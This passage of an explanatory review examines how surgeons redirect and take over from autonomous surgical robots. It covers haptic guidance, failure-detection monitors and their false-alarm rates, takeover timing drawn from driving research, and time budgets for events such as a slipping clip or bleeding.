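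Krieger says that these exchanges were critical during training and that the robot no longer needed corrections by testing. The tests therefore don't show how well surgeons would use the announcements. He also doesn't say whether the robot waits for an answer. If it waited before every step, the surgeon would have to confirm 17 times and might start doing so without thinking. If it went ahead unless the surgeon objected, a distracted surgeon's silence would count as consent. A reasonable compromise would be to require confirmation only before steps that are hard to undo, especially the two cuts.

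### Sharing the instrument through forces

Verbal instructions are awkward for small corrections, such as moving an instrument two millimetres. In haptic shared control, the surgeon and the software move the same instrument at once, usually through a motorized handle. The surgeon feels the robot's guidance as a push on the hand and can push back. Blending velocities, as described earlier, also combines two commands, but it doesn't by itself let the surgeon feel when they differ.

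Engineers call the software's guides and barriers virtual fixtures. A guidance fixture draws the handle towards a path, while a forbidden-region fixture resists movement into a protected area, such as the space around the main bile duct. In a simple version, the force grows with distance:

force = k·d

Here *d* is the distance from the path, or the depth beyond the boundary, and *k* is the stiffness. For example, if the stiffness is 1 N/mm, a surgeon who pushes with 2 N gets 2 mm past the boundary before the forces balance. The boundary therefore has to start some distance from the structure it protects. The controller can instead reject any command that would cross the boundary, which is safer if the boundary is in the right place. But if the tissue has moved, a hard barrier may block a movement the patient needs.

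Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, tested guidance on a simulated da Vinci instrument. Participants steered it along a wire while trying not to touch the wire. Each person did the task without guidance and with two types of guidance that had the same maximum force. Linear guidance significantly reduced contacts and the time taken. Guidance with progressive stiffness showed consistent trends in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. Varga and colleagues suggest that simple feedback may suit inexperienced operators better.

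In that task the guidance and the person wanted the same thing. Redirection begins when the surgeon wants to leave the robot's path, and Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, come closer to that situation. Their simulation adds the two forces:

total force = human force + robot force

The instrument had to follow a straight line, go around an obstacle and return to the line. Zhang and colleagues trained the robot's software by trial and error, using three learning methods. They trained two versions with each method, one with a simulated partner that followed a fixed rule and the other with a partner that learned alongside it. Two people then took the partner's place, and each completed five runs with each of the six versions, for 60 runs in total.

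The versions that had practised with the fixed partner succeeded in all 30 runs. The other three versions succeeded in 10, 9 and 7 of their 10 runs. In the least successful version, the human and robot pushed against each other almost constantly, and most of their effort cancelled out. The robot had probably adapted to habits of its software partner that real people didn't share.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a test with two operators can show only that the method can work. They had also tuned the hand control using the same two people's movements. The force limits are another problem for surgery, because the human and the robot could each apply at most 0.04 N in any one direction. A person pushing as hard as the system allowed could therefore cancel the robot's full force but not overcome it. A surgical version should give the surgeon a higher limit than the robot.

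How hard the robot should push depends partly on the user's preference. In *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026), people cut artificial tissue with the robot's guidance. Some found the forces too strong and wanted more freedom, while others found them close to ideal. Adjustable force would suit both groups, but the surgical team would need to know which setting was active.

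### When redirection goes wrong

Surgeons often speak in shorthand, because a human assistant can see what they mean. "Left" could mean the left of the screen, the patient's left or the left instrument. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) presents software that interprets vague requests by considering what each tool can do. It resolved 58.3% of requests based on videos of gallbladder surgery. The software also estimates its own uncertainty and flags doubtful commands. This matters more than the success rate at this stage, because a wrong guess could put a clip on the wrong tube and asking a question takes a few seconds. Colan and colleagues describe a similar precaution in a voice-controlled camera system, which gives the surgeon feedback to confirm the command.

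Even a clear correction can take effect too late. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) measured the delay in a non-surgical robot that performs tasks such as scratching a person's skin. The robot changed its movement an average of 1.7 seconds after the user finished speaking, of which the language model took 1.3 seconds and the motion planner 0.4. An instrument moving at 10 mm/s would travel 17 mm in that time, compared with 1 mm for the halt in the earlier example. It would also keep moving while the surgeon spoke. Faster software would shorten the delay, but when harm is seconds away the surgeon should halt the robot first and redirect it afterwards.

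The robot may also follow a mistaken instruction. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) tested a robot that steers an endoscope, a camera for viewing inside the body, towards targets outside its current view. On one region of animal tissue, the robot found the intended target every time with the standard instruction, but missed it eight times when the researchers named the wrong region. The wrong instruction was enough to make the robot miss, although this doesn't prove that it went exactly where the instruction directed it.

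In a gallbladder operation, a surgeon could mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct and redirect a robot that was about to clip the correct one. A robot that automatically refused such corrections would be dangerous too, because the surgeon may know something that the cameras can't show. Before a step that is hard to undo, the robot could hold still, display the conflict and let the surgeon decide.

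Researchers can test for this problem by deliberately giving wrong corrections. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) does this with a tabletop robot arm, using inverted corrections that keep the same object and destination. If a robot recovers equally well after a correct instruction and an inverted one, the words probably made no difference. A similar test of SRT-H on tissue outside the body could separate its response to a surgeon's correction from its ability to recover by itself. It would also show how readily the robot follows a wrong correction when a surgeon misspeaks.

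## When should the robot stop and call the surgeon?

The halts and corrections described so far mostly depend on a surgeon noticing a problem. A robot can also monitor its own work and issue a takeover request when it is likely to fail. Researchers have tested such monitors in simulation, on artificial models and on animal tissue outside the body. They have also run error detectors on recorded video of real operations, but no robot in these studies called a surgeon while operating on a patient.

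### Watching the robot or waiting for a request

If the surgeon decides when to intervene, the robot needs no extra software, and the surgeon can react to things that no sensor measures. However, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* that somebody has to watch the robot continuously and predict accurately what it will do next. A surgeon who does this properly can do little else, so the robot saves less effort than it seems to.

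If the robot requests a takeover when it needs one, the surgeon can give some attention to other tasks. But the monitor that triggers these requests may miss a failure when the surgeon is least prepared for one, or interrupt the surgeon unnecessarily. Thompson and colleagues also count unnecessary requests as a safety problem, because they can distract an expert whom another patient needs.

STAR, the older suturing robot from Axel Krieger's laboratory, divides the work in a similar way. The University of Maryland, where Krieger then worked, describes a control method that assigns each step to the surgeon or the robot, depending on how well each can perform it. In tests on synthetic tissue, STAR sutured alone when its confidence was high and otherwise prompted the operator to help adjust the position of the stitch. Redirecting the robot in this way requires less work from the surgeon than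 taking over fully.

Even if a robot can call the surgeon, the surgeon must also be able to intervene without being called. According to the review *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, surgeons working with robots generally keep authority over decisions during the operation and over emergency takeover. Calls from the robot and takeovers started by the surgeon therefore work best together, though a surgeon who comes to rely on the calls may watch less closely.

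### From uncertainty to an alarm

A monitor first needs a number that rises when the robot is likely to fail. One way to get it is to train several models on the same task and measure how much their proposed movements differ:

variance = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here *N* is the number of models, *pᵢ* is the movement that model *i* proposes, and *p̄* is the average of the proposals. Suppose five models propose moving an instrument 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 mm. The average is 10 mm and the variance is 0.4 mm². If they propose 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 mm, the average is still 10 mm but the variance is 32 mm². A robot that follows the average would make the same movement both times, and only the variance would show that the second one is doubtful.

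Disagreement between models is an imperfect sign of trouble. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* that there may be two equally good ways around an obstacle, so models can disagree when nothing is wrong. Models that learned from the same data can also agree on a mistake.

The monitor then compares the number with a threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold at the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs, without using any examples of failure. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of setting off a false alarm. That guarantee may not hold for a patient whose anatomy differs from that in the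 19 runs, and it doesn't cover how many failures the monitor will catch.

Once the score crosses the threshold, the robot can warn the surgeon and carry on, halt, or request a takeover. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a graded response for general-purpose robot arms, in which the arm pauses, makes a small movement to escape the problem, and then returns to a safe state. This raised success rates in reaching for a door handle and placing objects. In surgery, the small movement could tear whatever the instrument is holding, so a surgical robot should probably go straight from pausing to requesting a takeover.

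### The soft-tissue experiment on the da Vinci Research Kit

Thompson and colleagues tested takeover requests on the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the da Vinci. The robot had to pull chicken muscle or cattle tissue, removed from the animal, into a chosen shape. A depth camera measured the tissue, and five models each proposed a movement towards the target. The robot carried out the average of these movements, then repeated the process.

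The team trained the models entirely on simulated box-shaped objects. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials that resembled this training but in only one of the 15 that didn't. These harder trials involved a poor grasping point, an unfamiliar tissue shape, or a target, such as a fold, that needs several different movements in sequence.

The amount of disagreement among the models was a poor guide to failure, but the change in disagreement at the first step was much better. The proposals usually converged sharply when the robot was going to succeed and less when it was going to fail, so the robot could ask for help near the start of the task. The team also tried to estimate uncertainty with a single model by randomly switching off parts of it, but that version failed all ten trials, even though the tasks were familiar.

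The team used 30 trials to set thresholds for position and rotation, then ran 40 more, half on chicken and half on cattle tissue. Without help, the robot failed in 21 of those 40.

| Threshold that triggers a request | Failures caught, out of 21 | Unnecessary requests, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 4 |
| Rotation | 19 | 8 |
| Either one | 20 | 9 |

When the robot requested a takeover, a person finished the task by teleoperation. This reduced failures from 52.5% of trials to 5% when the monitor used either the position or the rotation threshold alone. The remaining failures were the two that the monitor missed, so the person must have succeeded in every requested takeover where the robot would otherwise have failed.

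Much of that improvement reflects the person's skill. People had made the target shapes by teleoperation, so they could presumably have done all 40 trials that way. The monitor was useful because it left some of the work to the robot. With the position threshold, the robot worked alone in 17 of the 40 trials (43%) and succeeded in 15. Thompson and colleagues report that about 79% of trials stayed autonomous, but that figure is 15 of the 19 trials in which the robot needed no help.

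In a further ten trials, a person teleoperated one arm while the robot controlled the other. All ten succeeded, but the position threshold triggered seven requests when only one was necessary. The rotation threshold, which had given more false alarms in the first task, triggered only the necessary one. A threshold that works for one task may therefore need recalibrating for another. The team judged success by the tissue's final shape, which doesn't show whether the tissue was damaged or how smooth the changes of control were.

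### Failures that disagreement detects late or misses

Empleo and colleagues used disagreement to monitor a robot pushing a needle through a simulated suturing pad. Their design returns control to the surgeon when the situation looks too unfamiliar, but in the tests they let the robot continue so they could see what it did. In one example, the needle fell at step 8, but the monitor didn't detect the problem until step 30. The pad and the instrument mostly hid the needle, so the image may have changed very little when it fell.

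Moving the camera to a poor angle, by contrast, set off the detector throughout. The detector was responding to how unfamiliar the picture was, not how dangerous the situation was. Surgeons often move the camera, so a detector like this could raise many alarms over harmless changes.

Huang and colleagues' software instead learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes after a given series of commands, then scores how poorly the actual image fits that pattern. They tested it on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four tasks. Two tasks were simulated (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post), and two used a real robot (pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt).

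With a camera on the instrument's wrist, the software caught 95.6% of failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. An adapted version of Thompson's disagreement method caught only 32.2% at the same false-alarm rate, and it missed all 40 runs in which a needle or ring slipped in the grasper. This suggests that disagreement is a poor way to detect problems that start outside the robot's software, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the adapted version used three models instead of five and was tested on different tasks.

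The new method's performance depended heavily on the camera's position. It caught only 46.2% of failures from a fixed camera overlooking the workspace. Operations normally rely on an endoscope, and it is unclear whether its results would be closer to those of the fixed camera or the wrist camera. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures. The wrist-camera version caught 98.7% of those but 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally, which are probably a better guide to real use.

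Failures were detected an average of 0.98 seconds after they began. An instrument moving at 10 mm/s would travel almost 10 mm in that time, and another millimetre while stopping, as in the earlier example. The average delay ranged from 0.07 seconds, when simulated blood obscured the picture, to 3.4 seconds, when the needle task started from an unfamiliar position.

### Predicting failure inside a blood vessel

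In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to give surgeons advance warning of failures by a robot that steers a guidewire and catheter through the veins of the head. Doctors use this kind of route to place electrodes beside the brain without opening the skull. The team divided the route into two stages: a longer one from the neck into the large vein that runs along the top of the brain, and a shorter one along that vein.

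The steering software learned by trial and error in simulation. The team then trained a separate predictor for each stage on recordings of the software's successes and failures. At every control step, the predictor estimated the probability that the run would fail within the next 20 steps. An estimate of 50% or more triggered a visual warning.

In 1,000 simulated runs, the predictors caught 205 of 206 failures, or 99.3% to 100% depending on the stage and the anatomy. They gave false alarms in 0.8% to 6.7% of successful runs. The median warning came 22 to 27 steps (about 2.9 to 3.6 seconds) before failure. The false-alarm rate was highest for the longer stage in a set of veins that the software had not trained on, where the robot succeeded only 42% of the time.

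These figures may overstate how well the predictors work. Their inputs included how much of a run's allotted time had passed, and a simulated run that hadn't reached the target after about 60 seconds counted as a failure. Some warnings may therefore have meant only that time was nearly up, which is easier to predict than a wire entering the wrong branch.

The team then 3D-printed both sets of veins in rigid plastic and ran the robot 20 times under X-ray guidance. It reached the target 14 times. The predicted risk rose before failures, but also during successful runs. In the longer stage, the average estimate in successful runs was above the 50% warning level for much of the later part of the journey, so an operator would often have seen a warning when the robot was doing well. Robertshaw and colleagues think differences in movement, timing or tracking between the simulation and the physical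 model may explain this.

The controller could also act on the prediction without the operator, pulling the guidewire back for ten steps if the estimate stayed above 80% for six steps in a row. Robertshaw and colleagues had no matching runs without retraction, so they can't tell whether it helped and don't treat it as proven safe. Retraction could prolong the procedure, bring the wire into repeated contact with the vessel wall, or interrupt a run that would have recovered by itself.

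They also didn't measure contact force or injury to the vessel, and a rigid plastic vein can't show how a living one would respond. For now, they recommend that the operator switch the feature on and supervise it. They propose comparing operators working alone, operators with warnings, and operators with automatic retraction.

### Why most alarms could be false

A detector that looks accurate in the laboratory can give mostly false alarms in routine use, because a robot good enough for patients would rarely fail. Suppose that 2% of steps fail, and that a detector has 95% sensitivity (it catches 95% of failures) and 90% specificity (it gives no alarm on 90% of successful steps). In 1,000 steps there are 20 failures, and the detector catches 19. It also gives 98 false alarms on the 980 successful steps. The share of alarms that are real is:

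(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.019 / 0.117 ≈ 0.16

Only about one alarm in six is real. In a 17-step task, such as the clipping and cutting that SRT-H performed, the surgeon would get an average of two alarms per operation.

The table shows the same calculation for the detectors described above, assuming that each would keep its laboratory accuracy when only 2% of attempts fail.

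| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms among successes | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 95% | 10% | 16% |
| Thompson and colleagues, position threshold | 90.5% | 21.1% | 8% |
| Robertshaw and colleagues, longer stage in unfamiliar simulated veins | 99.3% | 6.7% | 23% |
| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 44% |

In the soft-tissue experiment, 19 of the 23 requests from the position threshold were justified, because the robot failed in more than half of the trials. With a more reliable robot, only about one in 12 requests from the same detector would be justified. Improving specificity is the most effective remedy. In the illustrative example, raising it from 90% to 99% would make about two in three requests justified.

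Changing the threshold can reduce false alarms too, but at the price of missing more failures. Thompson and colleagues express the balance as a cost to minimise:

cost = missed failures + *q* × unnecessary requests

Here *q* is the probability that an unnecessary request causes a failure elsewhere by distracting the surgeon. If *q* were 1%, the 98 false alarms in the example would do about as much harm as the one missed failure. The right value depends on the setting, because a surgeon supervising one robot has less to be distracted from than a surgeon supervising three.

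The threshold could also vary during an operation. Before the robot cuts a duct, a sensitive setting makes sense because a false alarm delays the operation by only a few seconds, while a missed error could permanently injure the patient. During a routine movement through open space, weak evidence of an error might justify a warning on the screen but not a halt.

Surgeons' interventions could help tune the monitor. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes how a general-purpose robot's software keeps calculating movements, without carrying them out, while a person is in control. The researchers then train one model to predict when a person would intervene and another to predict how that person's movements would differ from the robot's. A surgical version would need data on why each takeover happened, because takeovers made to save time could otherwise train the robot to request help needlessly.

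### Monitors that check the surgical step

Whether a movement is safe often depends on the step. For example, the robot should open its grasper to put something down, but not while carrying it. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh, 2019) describes an early monitor that checks movements against limits for each step. People used the Raven II, a research robot, to move blocks as a stand-in for removing damaged tissue. The team set limits for each of the task's six parts from the highest and lowest instrument positions and grasper angles in correct runs. When they altered recorded movements to imitate faults, the instruments often crossed a limit early enough to leave time for a correction.

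A year later, Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) replaced the fixed limits with neural networks in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*. One network recognised the surgeon's current gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue, and then activated another network trained to detect errors in that gesture.

The system's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of errors caught and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 for moving blocks in simulation and 0.76 for suturing on a practice model. The average reaction window was 1.7 seconds for moving blocks and 57 milliseconds for suturing. Even if all 57 milliseconds came before the error, no surgeon could respond that quickly, though software could start a halt.

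Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, detected errors in practice suturing and needle passing with an F1 score of 0.95. Their networks compared pairs of movements, which helps when there are few recorded errors to learn from. That score came from using a separate model for each gesture. Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026), in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, tested a version without gesture information, and it scored 0.70.

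Their own system combines video, instrument motion and written descriptions of gestures and errors, and scored 0.76 on the practice tasks. On video of suturing in real operations, which had no motion data, the best version scored 0.75 but classified only about 62% of the two-second segments correctly, so it is too unreliable to trigger takeover requests.

These four studies used movements by human operators, or altered recordings of them, so they don't show how well the monitors would detect an autonomous robot's errors. Many of the errors also wouldn't justify a takeover. For example, needing a second attempt to pick up a needle counts as an error, but a robot can often just try again. The more useful idea for takeover is that a monitor can help explain what went wrong if it recognises the step being performed.

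### What the request should tell the surgeon

A disagreement score or a failure probability does not explain the problem to the surgeon. Huang and colleagues leave identifying the type of failure to future work, and Thompson and colleagues plan to study how to display uncertainty. Without trials comparing different takeover requests, the best guide to designing them is what the surgeon needs in order to act.

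If a clip is slipping off the cystic artery, a useful request might be "Clip slipping on artery. Robot halted. Left grasper holding gallbladder. Take over right instrument," with a mark on the screen showing where the clip is. The surgeon then knows what is wrong, whether the robot is still moving, what must not be dropped, and which instrument to take. With only a "low confidence" alarm, the surgeon would have to work all of this out while the artery may be starting to bleed.

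The request should also indicate how urgent the problem is. The robot can't always estimate how long the surgeon has to take over, but it can use different sounds for a warning, a request that can wait and an emergency. The sound matters because the surgeon may not be looking at the screen.

When most alarms are false, letting the robot continue will often be the right response. The surgeon therefore needs to see the evidence quickly, perhaps as a short replay of the moment the score rose, with the relevant area marked. The surgeon should be able to dismiss the alarm with one action, except before a step that is hard to undo.

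When the monitor detects a problem but can't identify its cause, the request to the surgeon should list the cause as unknown, because a confident but wrong explanation could direct the surgeon's attention to the wrong place. Simple checks can be more informative in these cases than a sophisticated detector. Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated check may be enough to catch a frozen camera. Such a check could also identify the fault exactly.

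If the surgeon doesn't respond, the robot should stay halted and alert the rest of the team.

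## How long does a takeover take, and how much time is there?

No published study appears to have timed surgeons taking over from a robot during an automated task. The best estimates combine surgeons' reaction times with research on driving, where takeovers average about 2.7 seconds but some take much longer. The time available in surgery ranges from less than a second, when a moving tool is close to a vessel, to minutes, when a clip comes off the duct that drains the gallbladder.

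### The parts of a takeover

A takeover that the robot requests has six parts. The software detects the problem and signals it. The surgeon then notices the signal, reaches the controls, decides what to do, and carries out the first action that helps the patient. The table breaks down an illustrative case in which a clip slips off the cystic artery.

| Part | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the slipping clip | 1.0 s | Average delay of Huang and colleagues' detector, on other tasks |
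| The robot issues a takeover request | 0.1 s | Assumption |
| The surgeon notices the request | 0.6 s | Surgeons' reaction times while operating a robot |
| The surgeon reaches the handle and matches its grip | 1.0 s | Assumption, allowing 0.4 s for the reach |
| The surgeon decides what to do | 0.8 s | Assumption |
| The surgeon moves the instrument and grips the artery | 1.5 s | Assumption |

Takeover time runs from the request to the start of manual control, so it covers 2.4 of the 5.0 seconds during which the artery bleeds or threatens to bleed. A manufacturer that reported takeover time alone would leave out more than half of the delay.

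The reaction times come from studies cited in *MiDAS* (2026), which describes a system for recording robotic surgery. Surgeons in those studies reacted in about 0.32 to 0.33 seconds at baseline and 0.4 to 0.9 seconds while operating a robot, with harder tasks slowing them more. They were already working at the controls, so a supervisor who has looked away would probably be slower. The time for the reach comes from *RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how promptly robots act, which cites 0.42 seconds for a fast 30 cm reach to grasp an object.

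Some parts of a takeover can overlap, since a surgeon can decide what to do while reaching for the handle. If the surgeon spots the problem before the software does, there is no takeover request to measure from, so a study of such takeovers would have to measure from the moment the problem became visible.

Experienced supervisors can also take longer to decide to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels and to help when it ran into difficulty. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to solve the problem itself. Only five participants were in the most experienced group, and waiting to help the robot put no one at risk of injury. In surgery, waiting would be sensible after a missed grasp but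 dangerous when a clip is slipping.

### From first movement to steady control

A surgeon who has started to move the instrument may still overshoot or grip too hard for several seconds, so a study should also measure how long performance takes to become stable after manual control begins. It could record when the instrument's path, speed and force return to that surgeon's normal range under manual control.

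Driving researchers have not agreed on when manual control begins. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) explain that some studies measure takeover time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others measure it until the first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer deliberate input, partly because the time drivers need to get into position varies little between situations. In surgery, the equivalents would be touching the handle and making the first purposeful movement. The time between them could be long if the surgeon has to turn and close the handle to match the instrument.

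Researchers agree even less about what counts as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the driving literature, including steering, lane position and the driver's workload, but no accepted standard. A single indicator can mislead. For example, a driver may stay well clear of an obstacle only by braking violently, and a surgeon could take over quickly but tear the tissue.

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) provides a rare measurement of the time between stopping a robot and controlling it effectively by hand. In 20 trials with an industrial bolt-tightening robot, this took an operator 3 to 10 seconds using a force-feedback handle. These times exclude noticing a fault, and the team leaves a study with several operators to future work. Even so, the range suggests that the one second allowed above for reaching and matching the handle may be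 optimistic.

### What surgical researchers have measured

The 2022 framework *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* notes that researchers rarely test handovers, and identifies time as the most crucial factor in a handover. It scores measurements out of nine according to how well they apply across tasks, how closely they reflect quality and how much they matter clinically. Reaction time scores eight and completion time six. The framework defines reaction time as how quickly the robot responds to an unexpected event, either by dealing with it or by calling the surgeon. It has no separate score for how long the surgeon then takes.

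Later work has measured other outcomes, such as completion time and users' confidence in the studies that Colan and colleagues reviewed. Another experiment used a da Vinci console, but its participants took over a simulated car.

*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports in vivo trials (on a living body) of a robot that controlled the surgeon's view. A surgeon with 27 years' experience never had to correct the view by hand, while one with five years' experience did so four times. The automation ran for 90.8% of the first operation and 76.6% of the second. These figures don't show how quickly either surgeon could take control. With only one surgeon at each level of experience, they also can't show how much of the difference was due to experience.

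A direct test could use a robot that clips vessels in pig gallbladders outside the body. Researchers would cause a failure, such as a dropped clip, and time each part of the surgeon's response. The 2022 framework suggests creating unexpected events by hand to test a robot's robustness. The failures would have to come at irregular intervals because, as Zhao and colleagues note, people learn to anticipate events that always follow the same delay.

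### What the driving review found

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles from 2010 to 2025. They cite an analysis of 520 driver takeover cases in which mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. They also cite 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds for these cases. The manufacturers' drivers may have been faster because they were expecting to intervene.

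A minority of drivers need much longer than the rest to take over, so a system that allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little. Results from simulators can also differ substantially from those in real cars.

Drivers given less time to take over tend to respond faster, but also to overreact and control the car less well. A short takeover time is therefore not necessarily a good result. Extra time brings little benefit beyond a certain point, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

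Many studies use a budget of seven seconds for distracted drivers, but some find that this leaves drivers with poor situational awareness or is too short for most of them. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose adjusting the budget to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has to act after taking control. In the studies where it could be calculated, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In one experiment that tested buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions below the researchers' chosen limit.

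Distraction generally lengthens takeovers, especially when the other task is mentally demanding. One study found that older drivers were slower, while another found no significant difference by age. Drivers probably get faster with repeated requests, because someone who has just answered one knows the signal and expects another. Experiments with several requests in an hour may therefore underestimate how long people would take to respond to a rare failure.

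### What should carry over to surgery

Takeover times measured in cars shouldn't be applied directly to an operating theatre. The patterns found in those studies are more likely to carry over, because they depend on how people divide their attention and work under pressure. Surgeons' takeover times will also vary, and a few surgeons will be much slower than average. A surgeon absorbed in a scan will probably respond later than one watching the instruments. Surgeons who take over quickly enough after a morning of practice may be slower when the robot fails for the first time in six months.

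The largest difference from driving is that a surgeon can often stop the robot first and decide what to do afterwards. Stopping suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash, so a driver may have to steer while still working out what is wrong. When an instrument heads the wrong way, a surgeon only has to notice and press stop. If nothing is bleeding and the instruments are holding the tissue safely, taking another 30 seconds to choose the next step may do no harm.

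A surgical robot therefore needs two time limits, one for stopping the robot and one for how long the patient can wait afterwards. False alarms also tend to do less harm than in a car, where an unnecessary swerve can cause a crash, so surgeons can stop the robot on weaker evidence.

The contrast with driving has exceptions. Liang and colleagues describe automated cars that slow down while asking the driver to take over, which also gives the driver more time. When an artery is already bleeding, the surgeon has to act quickly with incomplete information, as a driver does.

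Takeover could also be slower in surgery than in a car. A driver returns to one steering wheel in a familiar position, but a surgeon may return to several instruments, one holding a vessel and another lifting an organ.

### How far the robot moves while the surgeon reacts

In the earlier stopping example, an instrument moving at 10 mm/s travelled 1.0 mm after receiving the stop command. *ARTS* (2026), which describes a three-armed research robot, reports a measured stopping distance of 0.72 mm at the same speed. The surgeon's reaction time adds to either figure:

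distance while reacting = speed × reaction time

A surgeon who takes 0.5 seconds to react adds 5 mm, for a total of 6 mm, and one who takes 2 seconds adds 20 mm, for a total of 21 mm.

Somebody who is ready to stop the robot can realistically do so in half a second. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people stopped an unexpected robot movement by releasing a button they were already holding. They took 0.53 seconds on average, but a response two standard deviations slower took 1.42 seconds. At 10 mm/s, the instrument would travel 5.3 mm and 14.2 mm in those times. The experiment wasn't surgical, and a surgeon who first had to find a pedal would take longer.

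Slowing the robot shortens its stopping distance much more than better brakes would, because the robot covers most of that distance while the surgeon is reacting. With the same response delay and braking as in the earlier example, the robot can stop within 2 mm if it moves no faster than about 3.5 mm/s and the surgeon reacts in 0.5 seconds. If the surgeon needs 2 seconds, the limit is just under 1 mm/s. At that lower speed, a 30 mm cut would take at least half a minute.

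In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) limit the tools of a robot that cuts tumours out of artificial kidneys to 2 mm/s in tissue, 5 mm/s near tissue and 60 mm/s in free space. At the highest speed, a tool would travel 30 mm if the surgeon took half a second to react, so the safety of these limits depends on how accurately the robot judges where free space ends.

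### Time budgets for a drifting tool, a slipping clip and bleeding

Kilmer and colleagues give one of the few explicit time budgets for a surgical robot. Their robot aims to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour. A tool moving at 2 mm/s would cross that margin in 3 seconds if it turned straight towards the tumour, so the supervisor would have 3 seconds to respond.

The supervisor could have less than 3 seconds. In eight operations on the artificial kidneys, the margin differed from the plan by an average of 1.61 mm. If the tool were already 1.61 mm too close to the tumour, the supervisor would have about 2.2 seconds. Kilmer and colleagues also note that healthy tissue increasingly hides the tumour as the cut gets deeper, and that surgeons often learn that they cut into a tumour only from the laboratory, hours or days later. The supervisor might therefore not realise that the 3 seconds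 had begun. This helps explain why the team relies mainly on the supervisor approving each planned cut before the arm moves.

By the same calculation, a tool moving at 10 mm/s would reach a vessel 5 mm away in only 0.5 seconds. The average person in the button experiment would have reacted too late, even if the robot had stopped instantly.

There seems to be no published figure for how long a surgeon has to respond to a slipping clip, and the time would depend on what the clip is closing. A clip that comes off the cystic duct lets bile leak, and the surgeon usually has minutes to put on another, but one that comes off the cystic artery causes bleeding at once. While either clip is still partly in place, the surgeon may have a few seconds or much longer, because nobody can reliably predict when it will come off.

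As an example of brisk bleeding, Zhao and colleagues cite a training model of a thigh that lost about 99 mL of simulated blood in 24 seconds, or 4.1 mL/s. The cystic artery is much smaller and would probably bleed more slowly, but it takes less blood to obscure the small area the camera shows. If 10 to 20 mL hid the artery, the surgeon would lose sight of it in about 2.4 to 5 seconds at 4.1 mL/s, or 10 to 20 seconds at 1 mL/s.

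The blood loss becomes life-threatening later. At 4.1 mL/s, an adult loses about 1.2 litres in five minutes, roughly a quarter of their blood. But once the surgeon can no longer see the artery, stopping the bleeding takes longer and the surgeon is more likely to clamp or clip the wrong structure.

| Event | Rough time budget | Basis | Would a halt help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool moving at 10 mm/s, 5 mm from a vessel | 0.5 s | Distance divided by speed | Yes, but a person would probably be too late |
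| Tool cutting at 2 mm/s, 6 mm from a tumour | 3 s | Kilmer and colleagues' calculation | Yes |
| Clip off the cystic duct | Minutes | Judgement | Yes, while the surgeon prepares another clip |
| Artery bleeding at 1 mL/s | 10–20 s until blood hides it | Assumed rate and volume | Not by itself |
| Artery bleeding at 4.1 mL/s | 2.4–5 s until blood hides it | Rate from the thigh model, assumed volume | Not by itself |

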